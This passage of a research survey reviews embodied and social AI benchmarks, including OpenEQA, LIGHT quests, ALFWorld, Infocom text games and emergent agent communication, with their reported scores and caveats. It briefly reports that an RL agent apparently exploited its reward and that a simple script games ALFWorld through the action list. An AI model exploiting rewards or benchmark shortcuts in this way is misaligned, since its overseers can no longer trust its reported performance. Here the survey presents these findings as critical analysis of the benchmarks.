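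The objection matters beyond this dataset, because a benchmark can give an agent a body and a camera without testing either. For benchmarks with other characters, the equivalent check is to run an agent that ignores them. In TalkItOut, such an agent escapes a quarter of the time by choosing a door at random.

### OpenEQA and its human scores

*OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the task for models already trained on large amounts of text and images. People wrote its 1,636 questions after watching tours of more than 180 real homes and offices, which earlier projects had filmed or scanned. Two other people checked each question. Answers are free text, and the questions include whether another cookie jar would fit on the shelf and how to cool down a room.

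The benchmark has two versions. In the first, the model gets images from a recorded tour and only has to answer. In the second, which uses 557 of the questions, the agent starts in a simulated copy of a scanned home and has to explore, so only this version resembles the 2017 task.

A language model grades each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a person's answer. The final score is the average of (grade − 1) / 4, as a percentage, so a grade of 3 counts as 50%. On a sample of 300 answers, the model's grades correlated with human grades at 0.909, about as well as human graders agreed with one another. Exploring agents also get an efficiency score, which multiplies the score for each answer by l / max(p, l), where l is the number of steps in a reference route and p is the number the agent took. A perfect answer after four times the reference number of steps scores 25%.

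On the recorded tours, OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 49.6%, people scored 86.8%, and GPT-4 without images scored 33.5%. In the exploring version, GPT-4V scored 41.8% with an efficiency of 7.5%. Its score was only about six points above the 35.5% that GPT-4 without images got on the same questions. The low efficiency is unsurprising because the baseline agents explored by a fixed rule that didn't depend on the question. People scored 85.1% on these questions, but they watched the recorded tour instead of exploring.

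The gap between GPT-4V and the blind model also depends on how Majumdar and colleagues handled refusals. When a model with images declined to answer, they substituted the blind model's guess. GPT-4V seldom declined, but agents that passed written image descriptions to GPT-4 declined up to 55% of the time, so much of their score came from the blind model. In *OpenEQA* (2024), its announcement of the benchmark, Meta called vision-language models "nearly 'blind'" on questions about spatial layout.

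### Results in 2025 and 2026

Models have improved since then, although the results come from different tests and are hard to put on one scale.

| Test | Who decides where to look | Model's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEQA, recorded tours, 2024 | Nobody; the tour is fixed | GPT-4V, 49.6% | 86.8% |
| OpenEQA, exploring, 2024 | A fixed exploration rule | GPT-4V, 41.8% | 85.1%, from the tour |
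| Six new sets of recorded views, 2026 | Nobody; the views are fixed | GPT-5.5, 57.7% | 85.9% |
| Questions after a household task, 2026 | The model, while doing the task | GPT-5.5, 73.6% | 74.1% |

The last two rows are from Jiang and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56.6% on the recorded views, close behind GPT-5.5, so the best models they tested were still nearly 30 points below people.

The questions behind the near-tie in the last row may be a weak test. One model completed none of the 220 household tasks and still answered 55.9% of the questions about what had happened. Jiang and colleagues screened the recorded questions with a blind model but did not do the same for these. On the tasks themselves, GPT-5.5 succeeded 83.2% of the time and people 97.7%.

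On the original OpenEQA questions, *UpstreamQA* (2026) reports 67.7% for GPT-4o, compared with GPT-4V's 49.6%. When a second model reasoned about the scene beforehand, GPT-4o's score fell to between 47.8% and 59.7%, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 58.8% to as much as 67.8%.

Agents that explore for themselves have improved too. In *Hierarchical Floorplan-Guided Vision-Language Exploration for Embodied Question Answering* (Gassol Puigjaner and Alexis, 2026), a vision-language model chooses between searching a known room, returning to an object for a better view, and looking for a new kind of room. With this system, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Pro each answered 75.0% of 108 OpenEQA questions correctly when choosing from listed answers, but only 44.4% and 56.5%, respectively, when answering in their own words. Scores on multiple-choice and open questions therefore aren't directly comparable.

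Unlike the 2017 agent, the system also receives a rough floor plan showing which rooms connect. Without the floor plan, Gemini's multiple-choice score dropped to 64.8%. Gassol Puigjaner and Alexis compared their system only with other systems that explore, so there is no human or blind score for comparison.

The newest results are in *EmbodiedBrain* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its system scored 77.6% on HM-EQA, a widely used set of questions about scanned homes, against 58.4% for the 2024 system Explore-EQA. The system ran on a Qwen model, and Du and colleagues used the stronger GPT-6 Astra only for other tasks, so current models can probably score higher.

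Their harness handles much of the perception and movement for the model. It builds a map from a depth camera as the agent moves and records where objects were. The model chooses a destination on the map, and ordinary navigation software moves the agent there. In a separate test on household tasks, the model succeeded 64.6% of the time with this arrangement and 22.8% when it had to steer with simple movement commands. Steering from a first-person view is still hard for a model that can plan well, and a high score on embodied questions may hide this difficulty.

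According to *ASENA* (2026), the agent in HM-EQA teleports between viewpoints, and its step budget is three times the square root of the floor area. The number of steps therefore doesn't measure how far the agent travels. A home of 100 square metres allows 30 steps, so Du and colleagues' average of 0.20 of the budget would be about six. *ActiveFly-Bench* (2026) adds that many of these benchmarks have no reference route, so the score can't show whether a wrong answer came from poor exploration or poor reasoning.

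### A questioner who isn't in the house

In embodied question answering, the agent receives a question, explores a house, and then gives an answer, which ends the episode. It can't speak until it has finished exploring, so it can't ask a clarifying question such as "which car?" In EQA v1 it never needs to, because the program that generates the questions discards any about an object that appears more than once.

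The questioner has no position in the world either. One of OpenEQA's example questions is phrased as if it came from someone on the couch watching television, who wants to know which way to turn to find the kitchen. Nobody is on the couch, so the agent has to imagine the speaker's position from the wording alone. It also never has to consider what the questioner already knows, because the same answer is correct whoever asks.

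Some successors to EQA v1 add social elements. According to *ERQA-Plus* (2026), EQA-MX adds gestures to the spoken question, and DialFRED lets an agent ask for clarification during a household task. SocialAI goes further by letting the agent switch between moving and speaking at any step. Newer first-person tests include questions about the other people in view, whereas EQA v1 questions cover only the house and its contents.

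## LIGHT: talking and acting in a written fantasy world

LIGHT, a text adventure that Urbanek and colleagues released in 2019, always puts a second character in the room with the agent. That character can reply, hand things over, steal or hit, and the agent receives all of this as text. In embodied question answering, the agent sees through a camera but has nobody to talk to.

LIGHT has 663 locations, 3,462 objects and 1,755 characters (later papers report 1,775). Crowdworkers wrote nearly all of it. Each location has a description, a backstory and a list of the things and people that might be there. Each object has a description and tags that record whether a character can pick it up, wear it, eat it or put something in it. Each character has a persona, usually three to five sentences of self-description. The gravedigger, for example, is badly paid and lonely, and would like some living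 company.

Players can say anything, but their actions must fit one of 13 patterns built on verbs such as get, put, give, steal, wear, eat, hug and hit. They can also use one of 22 emotes, such as nod, sigh and wink.

### A king, a servant and a small bucket

In one recorded game, a king and a servant meet in the foyer of a castle. The servant asks how to help. The king hands over his scepter to be polished, then decides that the jewels in his crown are loose and hands over the crown too. The servant drops it and claims to have been frightened by a bearskin rug.

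LIGHT stores its world as a graph, with people, objects and rooms as points and relations such as "is carrying" as links between them. Before each action the game checks some conditions, and if they hold, it changes the links:

| Action | What the game checks | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| King gives scepter to servant | Both are in the room; the king has the scepter | The servant carries the scepter |
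| Servant puts scepter in small bucket | The bucket is in the room and can hold things; the servant carries the scepter | The bucket holds the scepter |
| King gives crown to servant | Both are in the room; the king has the crown | The servant carries the crown |
| Servant drops crown | The servant carries the crown | The crown lies in the room |
| Servant gets scepter from small bucket | The bucket is in the room and holds the scepter | The servant carries the scepter |

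The king also sighs and laughs. These are emotes, which notify nearby characters but don't change the graph. LIGHT has no verb for polishing, so the characters can only talk about it, and the king can't check the servant's claim that the scepter is almost ready.

A model playing the king receives one long text made up of labeled pieces: the name and description of the foyer, the servant's name, the king's own name and persona, a description of every object, and everything the two characters have said and done so far. It does not receive the servant's persona. It also gets no list of who is carrying what, so it has to work out from the earlier actions that the scepter is in the bucket.

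### Guessing what a person did next

To collect such games, Urbanek and colleagues paired crowdworkers, gave each a character, and let them take turns. A turn could contain one line of speech and one action or emote. Workers had to pass a test before they could play, rated each other afterwards, and lost access if they habitually took more than two minutes to reply. The resulting dataset has 10,777 conversations, and its training portion contains 110,877 lines of speech but only 20,256 actions.

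These characters had no goals, so Urbanek and colleagues scored a model on predicting the human player's next move from the conversation so far. The model had to pick the real next line from 20 candidates, the real action from those possible at that moment, or the real emote from all 22. Six kinds of location, including frozen tundra and an underwater city, appeared only in a separate test of unfamiliar settings.

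The two best models both used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The bi-ranker turns the conversation and each candidate response into separate lists of numbers and compares them. The cross-ranker reads the conversation and a candidate together. It is better at actions, but so slow that it would need almost seven hours to choose one reply from all the lines in the training set.

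| Percentage correct | Next line | Next action | Next emote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess, familiar settings | 5.0 | 12.2 | 4.5 |
| Bi-ranker, familiar settings | 76.5 | 42.5 | 25.0 |
| Cross-ranker, familiar settings | 74.9 | 50.7 | 25.8 |
| People, familiar settings | 87.5 | 62.0 | 27.0 |
| Bi-ranker, unfamiliar settings | 70.5 | 38.8 | 25.7 |
| Cross-ranker, unfamiliar settings | 69.7 | 51.8 | 28.6 |
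| People, unfamiliar settings | 91.8 | 71.9 | 34.4 |

The human scores are low because the test measures agreement with one recorded player. A person who nods where the original player smiled gets no credit, even if nodding was reasonable. The people in the table had qualified by doing well on practice examples, and each of their scores is based on only 114 to 217 turns. The models' scores are mainly of historical interest now, but the test's limits would also apply to a modern model.

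Characters in LIGHT mostly act in response to what someone has said. When Urbanek and colleagues withheld parts of the text, the bi-ranker correctly predicted the next action 18.3% of the time from the earlier actions and emotes alone, and 39.4% of the time from the conversation alone.

The model's predictions also depended somewhat on who was speaking. It predicted that the servant would drop a potion when a wizard asked for a drink, give wine when another servant asked, and give water when a bear asked. The last prediction could reflect a crude idea of what bears want, or just an association between the words "bear" and "water", and the test doesn't show which.

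### Quests, and a partner who won't be persuaded

Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues (2020), in *How to Motivate Your Dragon*, gave the characters goals. Their dataset, LIGHT-Quests, has 7,486 quests. For each one, a crowdworker received a character, a setting and an action, and wrote why the character would do it, over three time spans. In one quest, a dragon is on a cliff with a knight. The dragon's immediate aim is to recover a stolen egg and punish the knight. Within days it wants the egg back in its hoard, and in the long run it wants the largest hoard any dragon has had. The worker also filled in a timeline of seven actions, in which the current action is "hit knight".

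People then played the quests against a trained model, producing 2,111 recorded games. A second model, the Dungeon Master, scored how well each line suited the character, and players had to earn enough points before they could act. The person playing the dragon hissed threats for several turns, then took the egg and hit the knight. People reached their action goal in 60% of games.

The learning agent has the following parts.

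- **The partner.** The other character is a language model trained on Reddit conversations, on LIGHT and on the games that people played for LIGHT-Quests. It has a persona but no motivation of its own, though its training taught it to respond to characters who have one. It stays fixed while the agent learns, because two models that learn together can drift away from English into a private code. It is therefore not a scripted peer, since it follows no hand-written rules, but it doesn't adapt either.
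- **The choice of words and actions.** The agent reads the setting, its persona, its motivation and the history, and picks from 4,710 actions and 22,672 lines, all taken from the human games. It never composes a sentence.
- **The switch.** After a set number of lines, the agent takes an action. In testing that number comes from the average human game, which had 10.74 lines and 2.18 actions, or about five lines per action. The agent therefore never decides for itself whether this is a moment to talk or to act.
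- **The reward for acting.** The agent earns 1 when the world reaches the goal state, whoever brings it about. An agent that wants a sword can pick one up or talk the partner into handing one over.
- **The reward for speaking.** If the human game had n lines, the agent earns 1/(2n) for a line that the human player used and another 1/(2n) if the Dungeon Master ranks the line among the likeliest. With n = 10, each part is worth 0.05, so ten lines that earn both are worth as much as the action goal. Persuading the partner earns nothing extra here.

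Ammanabrolu and colleagues tested the agent on 211 quests it had not seen. The best version learned first from Reddit and a collection of common-sense facts, then from LIGHT's own material, and finally by reinforcement learning.

| | Action goal | Speech goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier training, can speak and act | 41.8% | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Best version, can speak and act | 42.0% | 33.0% | 30.3% |
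| Best version, can only act | 46.9% | n/a | n/a |
| Best version, can only speak | 4.0% | 34.1% | 3.0% |
| Best version, can only speak, rewarded only for the action goal | 6.7% | 9.5% | 4.1% |

The earlier training nearly tripled the speech score but barely improved the action score. Training only on the LIGHT material before reinforcement learning reduced the action score to 11.5%. Ammanabrolu and colleagues suspect that the untrained version did well partly by exploiting the reward.

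The last two rows of the table matter most for a comparison of social benchmarks. An agent that could only talk got its partner to do what it wanted in 4% of quests. Dropping the speech reward raised this to 6.7%, so sounding natural and being persuasive were somewhat at odds. Ammanabrolu and colleagues conclude that doing something yourself is much easier than convincing someone else to do it. That is plausible, but the partner was a single fixed model that may have been hard to persuade whatever the agent said. In either case, an agent can do reasonably well on LIGHT-Quests without treating the other character as someone to persuade.

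### Manufactured quests and example stories

Most of the crowdworkers' quests involve getting an object or hitting or hugging someone, so an agent trained on them gets little practice at anything else. *Situated Dialogue Learning through Procedural Environment Generation* (Ammanabrolu, Jia and Riedl, 2021) used language models to write more quests. The program picks a character, finds a likely location, writes a motivation and the action that would satisfy it, and then adds any other characters, objects and neighbouring places the quest needs. About 89% of these quests could be completed. The agent trained on four pools of quests in turn, each with a more even mix of verbs than the one before.

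This raised the share of quests on which the best agent met both goals from 30.3% to 37.3%. Repeating the rare human quests more often, without writing anything new, gave 34.4%, more than half of the gain. Variety on its own was harmful, and the score fell to 20.7% when the program assembled its worlds at random, which could put a swamp next to a desert.

*Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) aims to get agents to behave in character. The method converts a short example story into a list of facts, such as "you drink coffee", and gives the agent a small bonus whenever a fact on the list becomes true in its own game. Agents were trained in a LIGHT world on stories about a thief, an adventurer, a thug and a bum. Readers then saw two games and had to say which agent was, for example, the thief, with an option to say they couldn't tell. Their accuracy ranged from 58% for the thief to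 73% for the thug. All the agents still completed the game. A persona can therefore be visible in how an agent reaches its goal, which LIGHT-Quests doesn't score directly.

### A body without eyes

The idea of "virtual embodiment" predates LIGHT. Urbanek and colleagues cite several position papers that recommend it as a strategy for language research, and Kovač and colleagues later applied the phrase to LIGHT. In LIGHT it means that a character has a location and possessions that limit what it can do. For example, a king can't give away a scepter he isn't holding, and a character can't hug someone in another room.

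This body places almost no limits on what the character perceives within the room. The dragon's player reads that a knight is here, along with the knight's armor and the golden egg. The player doesn't have to pick the knight out from the rocks, notice which way he is facing, or judge from his shoulders whether he has just sighed, because the sigh arrives as the word "sigh". In TalkItOut the agent has to find the wizard and walk up to him before any conversation can start, while in LIGHT the conversation starts at once. What stays hidden in LIGHT is mostly in the other character's head. (S3IT and ALIVE-World, two recent benchmarks, place characters with personas in a simulated space.)

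LIGHT exists only in text, so it can't show how much difficulty perception would add. Measuring that requires the same tasks in both text and embodied form.

### The same chores in text and in a simulator

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) takes six kinds of household task from ALFRED, a benchmark set in a simulated home with realistic images, and pairs each with a matching text game. A typical task is to heat a potato and put it on the countertop. In the simulator, the agent sees images and moves by small steps, turns and camera tilts. In the text game, it reads a list of what is on the table and types commands such as "go to microwave 1". The agent is alone in both versions, so ALFWorld tests the effect of having a body without involving social interaction.

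Shridhar and colleagues first tried plain reinforcement learning in the text game, with the agent writing its commands one word-piece at a time, but it made no progress. They estimated the chance of randomly generating a valid ten-piece command at about 7 in 10^44. They switched to imitation learning, with a hand-written expert correcting the agent as it played.

Their agent, BUTLER, learned in the text game and then had to work in the simulator with no further training. An object detector turned each image into a sentence of the kind the text game uses, and a route planner with a ready-made map carried out commands such as "go to microwave 1". Shridhar and colleagues also ran a version with perfect object detection that jumped straight to its destination. These are the success rates in rooms that were not in the training set:

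| Task | Text game | Simulator, perfect detection and jumping | Simulator, real detection and walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and place it | 50% | 31% | 24% |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 39% | 12% | 0% |
| Heat an object and place it | 83% | 60% | 16% |
| Cool an object and place it | 91% | 27% | 19% |
| One agent for all six kinds of task | 35% | 26% | 10% |

For the agent that handled all the tasks, success fell by 9 points when it moved from text to a simulator with perfect perception and navigation, and by another 16 when it had to detect objects and navigate on its own. Some of the first loss comes from physics that text ignores. For example, the agent can put a large pot in a small microwave in the text game, but may not be able to in the simulator. The table probably overstates the loss a little, because Shridhar and colleagues chose the best of eight training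 runs by text-game score.

Text training carried over to the simulator, and sometimes worked better than training there. In a comparison with perfect detection and jumping, an agent trained only on text scored 34.3% in unfamiliar rooms, against 23.1% for one trained only in the simulator. (These are peak scores, so they are higher than those in the table.) In rooms like those from training, the text-trained agent scored lower, at 27.1% against 33.6%. Training in text was also about seven times faster. Shridhar and colleagues suggest that text lets the agent learn the order of steps in a chore without the distraction of failed movements. The agent carries over knowledge such as washing the apple before putting it in the fridge, and looking through the drawers for a knife.

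Agents that chose the same typed commands directly from image features had a success rate of at most 6.0% in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 35% for the text agent in the text game. This comparison is the closest these studies come to directly measuring how much embodiment lowers performance, and it supports the view that seeing is harder than reading for a network trained from scratch. It doesn't test how agents deal with peers, and it predates large language models, which later researchers have tested mostly on the text half of ALFWorld.

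### Old adventure games, new players

Language models have improved a great deal at commercial text adventures without mastering them. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) collects 25 games that Infocom published, mostly in the 1980s, some of which take a person more than 30 hours. It measures progress by checkpoints on the way to the ending instead of the games' own points, which often reward wandering. Each model had 500 steps, could go back to any earlier moment, and kept the full history of the game in its prompt.

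On average, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 37.8% of the way through the games, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 got 33.9%. When the prompt also contained Infocom's official hint booklets, which are cryptic and stop short of a walkthrough, the scores rose to 70.0% and 68.0%. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in solving the puzzles, since models with the hints still have to read the game text and type commands.

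The models also lost track of where they were. In *Wishbringer*, most of them climbed a cliff and couldn't get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions in their own history. In *Zork*, they misremembered the room where they had dropped a matchbook. The information they needed was in the prompt in both games, which suggests that building a mental map is hard for them even in a text-only world. In BALROG, the prompt held just 16 observations, which partly explains why models forgot rooms there.

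Famous games raise a second problem, because models may have read about them. *Playing With AI* (2026), a study of chat models playing Zork I, notes that descriptions or walkthroughs may be in their training data. A newly invented game avoids this. The forum post *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a private game with ten rooms, three keys and a rotating room that the player turns with a crank after finding its missing handle. The poster made it in April as a test for new models, and Claude Opus 5 was the first to get out. This is one small game, but the result fits the general trend, and models newer than GPT-5 would probably get further in the Infocom games too.

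### Ninety-six per cent on ALFWorld

Models trained on the text half of ALFWorld score close to the maximum. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) gives an example of the input. The agent is in the middle of a room, sees an armchair 1 and a coffeetable 1, and has to put a pillow in the armchair, using ten commands such as "go to", "take", "open" and "heat". In *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 reached 96.1% after reinforcement learning, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version reached 90.1%. The previous leading method, GiGPO, reached 90.8% with the larger model.

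Models without such training can do far worse. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), Google's open model Gemma-4-26B, prompted to write out its thoughts between actions, succeeded in 20.1% of games. It solved nearly all the tasks that only required moving one object, and none that required cleaning, heating, cooling or a lamp. The paper's own method raised the success rate to 65.7%.

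The high scores are weaker evidence than they appear, as Chen and Chen (2026) showed with a short script in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*. The script counts how often each kind of object appeared in each kind of place in the training games, then visits the places in that order. At each place it checks only whether the object is there, and when it finds the object, it follows a fixed sequence of actions. The script solved all 134 games in unfamiliar rooms, in 9.7 steps on average, while ALFWorld's built-in expert solved 90.3%.

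Agents trained by reinforcement learning usually receive a list of the actions possible at each step, and "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" is on the list only if the bowl is in the cabinet. A script that read the list and ignored the room descriptions also solved every game.

Chen and Chen then tampered with the games and tested a 7-billion-parameter model that GiGPO had trained:

| What Chen and Chen changed | Success in unfamiliar rooms |
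|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.8% |
| Blanked out every description | 74.6% |
| Added false "take" actions to the list | 83.6% |
| Did both | 23.9% |
| Made 30% of object-handling actions fail without effect | 87.3% |
| Told the agent correctly where the object was | 99.3% |
| Told the agent a wrong location | 64.9% |

The model can manage with either source of information but needs at least one. The 74.6% with blank descriptions resembles the result for the blind models in embodied question answering, which beat agents that could look around. But the model here wasn't really blind, since it could get what it needed from the list of actions.

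The model was also poor at detecting its own failures. When an action silently failed, the model repeated it in only 13 of 403 cases. It usually detected the failure only later, when the next step was impossible. Chen and Chen caution that its training never included failures or false lists, so it may have lacked the experience to handle them rather than the ability to read.

The last two rows come closest to a social test. When a sentence in the task named a place, the model went there first in every unfamiliar game, whether or not the sentence was true. ALFWorld's instructions, like BabyAI's, are always sincere, so the model had never had a reason to check them. In TalkItOut, an agent with this habit would walk to whichever door the lying guide recommended if it happened to ask that guide first.

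## Emergent communication: agents that invent their own signals

BabyAI's commands, the questions in embodied question answering and the conversations in LIGHT are all in English or a fragment of it, which the agent has to learn. In research on emergent communication, two or more agents instead get a task they can't do alone and a set of symbols that have no meaning at first. Any meanings have to develop during training.

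One motive for this work is that a network trained to imitate text can learn which words go together without learning what they are for. Mordatch and Abbeel (2018), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, hold that an agent understands language if it can use language to reach its goals. They therefore reward their agents only for completing tasks, not for speaking well.

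### A flat world with private goals

The world is two-dimensional and contains coloured agents and landmarks. An agent can move and direct its gaze at a point. At each time step it can also utter one of 20 symbols, which all the other agents hear, or stay silent.

Each agent has a private goal with three parts: an action (go somewhere, look at something or do nothing), a location, and the agent that should act, which may be a different agent. For example, agent A's goal may be for agent B to go to a certain spot, and B can't know this unless A communicates it.

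An agent perceives every landmark at once, including those behind it, so it never has to search. Its view is egocentric: it perceives positions relative to itself, and the simulator also rotates each agent's axes by a random angle. A landmark at (3, 1) for one agent might be at (2, −2) for another, so the agents can't rely on words such as "leftmost". In the main experiments the agents can't see each other, and most of the information hidden from an agent concerns the other agents.

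All the agents run copies of the same neural network. They share one reward, the sum of everyone's results, so B benefits from carrying out A's goal and A has nothing to gain by misleading B.

### Training through a symbol

Mordatch and Abbeel trained the network by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each number in the network would change the reward. They wrote the simulation so that this calculation can run backwards through it, from the reward to the listener's movements and then to what the listener heard. Ordinary symbols interrupt the calculation because a speaker utters either symbol 7 or symbol 12, with nothing in between, so a tiny change in the network usually has no effect on what the listener hears.

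The Gumbel-Softmax estimator gets around this by having the speaker emit a weighted blend of all the symbols during training. If the network gives symbol k the probability p_k, the weight of k in the blend is

exp((log p_k + ε_k) / τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + ε_j) / τ),

where each ε is a random number that supplies the element of chance in picking a symbol, and τ controls how close the blend comes to a single symbol. Suppose three symbols have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the random numbers are 0, 1 and −0.5, and τ is 1, as it was in the experiments. The weights are then 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08, so the listener mostly hears the second symbol. If the network raises that symbol's probability a little, the blend shifts a little, and so does the listener's path.

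After training, the agents went back to uttering one whole symbol at a time. Their average reward was −0.392, compared with −0.332 during training and about −0.92 for agents that couldn't communicate.

### How a symbol comes to mean "red"

Suppose A's goal is for B to go to the red landmark, but A is told only the position. A has to learn to connect that position with the landmark there, and the landmark with its colour, which B can also perceive. At the start of training, A's symbols carry no information, so B does best by heading for the middle of all the landmarks.

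Then, by chance, A says symbol 7 slightly more often when the target is red. B can now get more reward by leaning slightly towards red when it hears 7. Once B does so, saying 7 for red raises the shared reward, so training makes A say it more often, which makes it a better clue for B. This continues until 7 means red. Another training run might have settled on 12. Because both agents run the same network, B will also say 7 when it needs A to go to the red landmark.

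So far, nothing stops A from using 12 for red as well. Mordatch and Abbeel discourage such synonyms by making rare symbols expensive. For each utterance of symbol k, the agents receive an extra reward of

log( n_k / (α + n − 1) ),

where n_k is the number of times the agents have uttered k, n is the number of utterances altogether, and α is a constant that allows for new symbols. If 7 accounts for 200 of 1,000 utterances and 12 for only 10, then (ignoring α) saying 7 costs about 1.6 and saying 12 costs about 4.6, so 12 falls out of use. Simply allowing fewer symbols worked badly, because training got stuck with one symbol covering several concepts. With the penalty, the agents tried out many symbols early on and later dropped the ones they didn't need.

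The agents also earned a reward at the end of each episode for guessing one another's goals correctly. The guesses played no part in choosing actions, so this reward trained what Riemer and colleagues call literal theory of mind, while the main reward required the functional kind. The guessing reward gave the agents an incentive to communicate clearly, in addition to the need to cooperate.

### Word order, pointing and pushing

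With two agents, a typical message was "go to" followed by a colour. Mordatch and Abbeel added these English labels afterwards. The verb came first because moving takes time, and a listener that hears "go to" can set off towards the middle of the landmarks, then adjust its course when it hears the colour. Mordatch and Abbeel note that this effect arises only when agents learn to speak and move together, so it is a small example of embodiment influencing language.

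The fixed order disappeared in larger groups, where agents also had to say whom they were addressing. They developed names for one another that were separate from the words for landmarks of the same colour. One agent said the equivalent of "go to, red, blue agent" and another "red agent, green, look at". Each symbol's meaning did not depend on its position. When the world had only one landmark, agents developed no word for it, since they had no other landmark to distinguish it from.

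Agents responded to ambiguous messages by compromising. If two landmarks had the same colour, the listener headed for the point midway between them. If two agents sent a third to different places, the third averaged the two instructions.

Mordatch and Abbeel then stopped the agents from sending symbols. When agents could see where others were looking, the speaker looked at the target landmark, and its partner treated this as pointing and went there. When they could see positions but not gazes, the speaker led its partner by walking to the landmark, although it earned nothing directly for going there. When the partner could see neither, the speaker pushed it to the target. Mordatch and Abbeel give examples of these strategies but not how often each appeared. Agents in LIGHT can't develop this kind of behaviour because their gestures come from a fixed list of 22 emotes whose meanings are already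 in English.

### Codes that fail on unfamiliar objects

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) argue in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* that results like these make the emergence of human-like language look easier than it is. By human-like they mainly mean compositional, meaning that the agents have separate words for "red" and "square" and combine them, instead of having one code for each kind of object.

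Their game has no space or movement. One agent, the answerer, sees an object with a colour, a style and a shape. There are four options for each, which makes 64 possible objects. The other agent, the questioner, has to report two of these properties, such as colour and shape, and only it knows which two. Each agent says one symbol per round for two rounds. Both earn 1 point if the questioner gets both properties right and lose 10 otherwise. Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest:

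| Questioner's vocabulary | Answerer's vocabulary | Answerer remembers the first round | Familiar objects, both properties right | Unseen objects, both right | Unseen objects, at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% | 94.9% |

When the agents had 64 symbols each, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own codes. For example, "14, 31" and "40, 1" both meant a filled red triangle. The agents failed on unseen objects because those objects had no codes.

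With 3 question words and 12 answer words, the agents could have used one question word for each property and one answer word for each of the twelve values. Instead, the questioner put its whole request into its first word, and the answerer's two words made sense only as a pair. A compositional code appeared only when Kottur and colleagues limited the answerer to four words and erased its memory between rounds. Then one question word meant "shape?" and another meant "color?", and the answer "1" always meant blue when the question was about color.

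The test had only 78 cases, from six possible requests for each of about 13 objects (a fifth of the 64), so the percentages correspond to 20, 30 and 58 correct answers. The gap between 20 and 58 is too wide to be explained by the choice of test objects, but 64 objects are easy to memorise.

### Larger worlds, messier codes

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues raised this objection in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020). In their game, a speaker sees an input with two to four attributes, each with between 4 and 100 possible values, and sends a message of fixed length. The listener has to reconstruct the whole input. Training left out a tenth of the possible combinations.

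Agents in large worlds handled the unseen combinations almost perfectly, and the correlation between world size and accuracy was 0.86. The effect remained when Chaabouni and colleagues held the number of training examples fixed, so it came from the variety of the examples. Tight limits on the messages were unnecessary and could do harm. In the larger worlds, agents failed to learn even the training examples unless there were many more possible messages than inputs, on average about six times as many.

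The codes that generalised were often not compositional. Chaabouni and colleagues measured this in several ways, one of which checks whether each position in a message has its own job, as in "red triangle", where the first word gives the colour and the second the shape. For each position j, they found the attribute a₁ that the symbol there reveals most about and the runner-up a₂, and averaged

( I(s_j; a₁) − I(s_j; a₂) ) / H(s_j)

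over all positions. I is the amount of information that the symbol carries about an attribute, and H is how much the symbol varies. A code in which every position concerns a single attribute, and carries nothing else, scores 1. Among codes that passed 98% accuracy on unseen inputs in one representative setting, scores ran from 0.02 to 0.72. Across 141 settings, only four showed a significant correlation between compositionality and generalisation on any measure.

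One of the clearer codes used three symbols to describe two attributes, each with 100 values. The third symbol alone identified the first attribute 89% of the time, and the second symbol alone identified the second attribute 68% of the time. The first symbol resolved the ambiguous cases. A person would have used one symbol for each attribute, with no ambiguity. Success on new combinations is therefore poor evidence that agents have invented anything like words.

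Kottur and colleagues relied on tight limits and Chaabouni and colleagues on variety, and later work suggests that several conditions matter together. According to a summary in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), Resnick and colleagues found that compositional codes need a middle range of capacity, because a channel that is too narrow can't carry such a code and a network that is too large can memorise instead of using one. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) adds the number of observers to these conditions. When four agents each perceived only part of a scene, compositional messages about physical properties developed in 90% of training runs on real video. Such messages developed for continuous properties such as mass but not for an object's category.

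Agents trained from scratch still do worse than people. In *Math Takes Two* (Cooper and Cooper, 2026), a speaker sees a picture of objects, some of them in rows and columns, and sends a message of at most eight characters from a set of eight (A, B, C, 0, 1, 2, + and *). The listener uses the message to pick the right picture from several. The final test includes shapes and quantities that neither has seen before. Pairs of people scored 87% and the trained networks 57% to 72%. People had an advantage because they could already count, and Cooper and Cooper chose the characters to make the task easier for humans. Their rules exclude models pretrained on human language or mathematics, because those would not have to invent anything.

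### Language models agreeing on a name

Pretrained models can still develop conventions, arbitrary choices shared by a group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 copies of a language model in a group and paired them at random. Each member of a pair picked a letter from a list of ten, winning 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five games and did not mention a larger group.

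Ashery and colleagues tested four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, and with each one the whole group ended up using the same letter. All but the oldest model agreed within about 15 rounds, and groups of 200 also reached agreement. Groups favoured some letters over others even when individuals had no preference. A single Llama 3.1 model choosing between Q and M for the first time picked M 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Groups still leaned towards M because the models reacted differently to the same history of wins and losses when the letters were swapped.

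Ashery and colleagues also planted agents that always used the other letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to convert everyone else.

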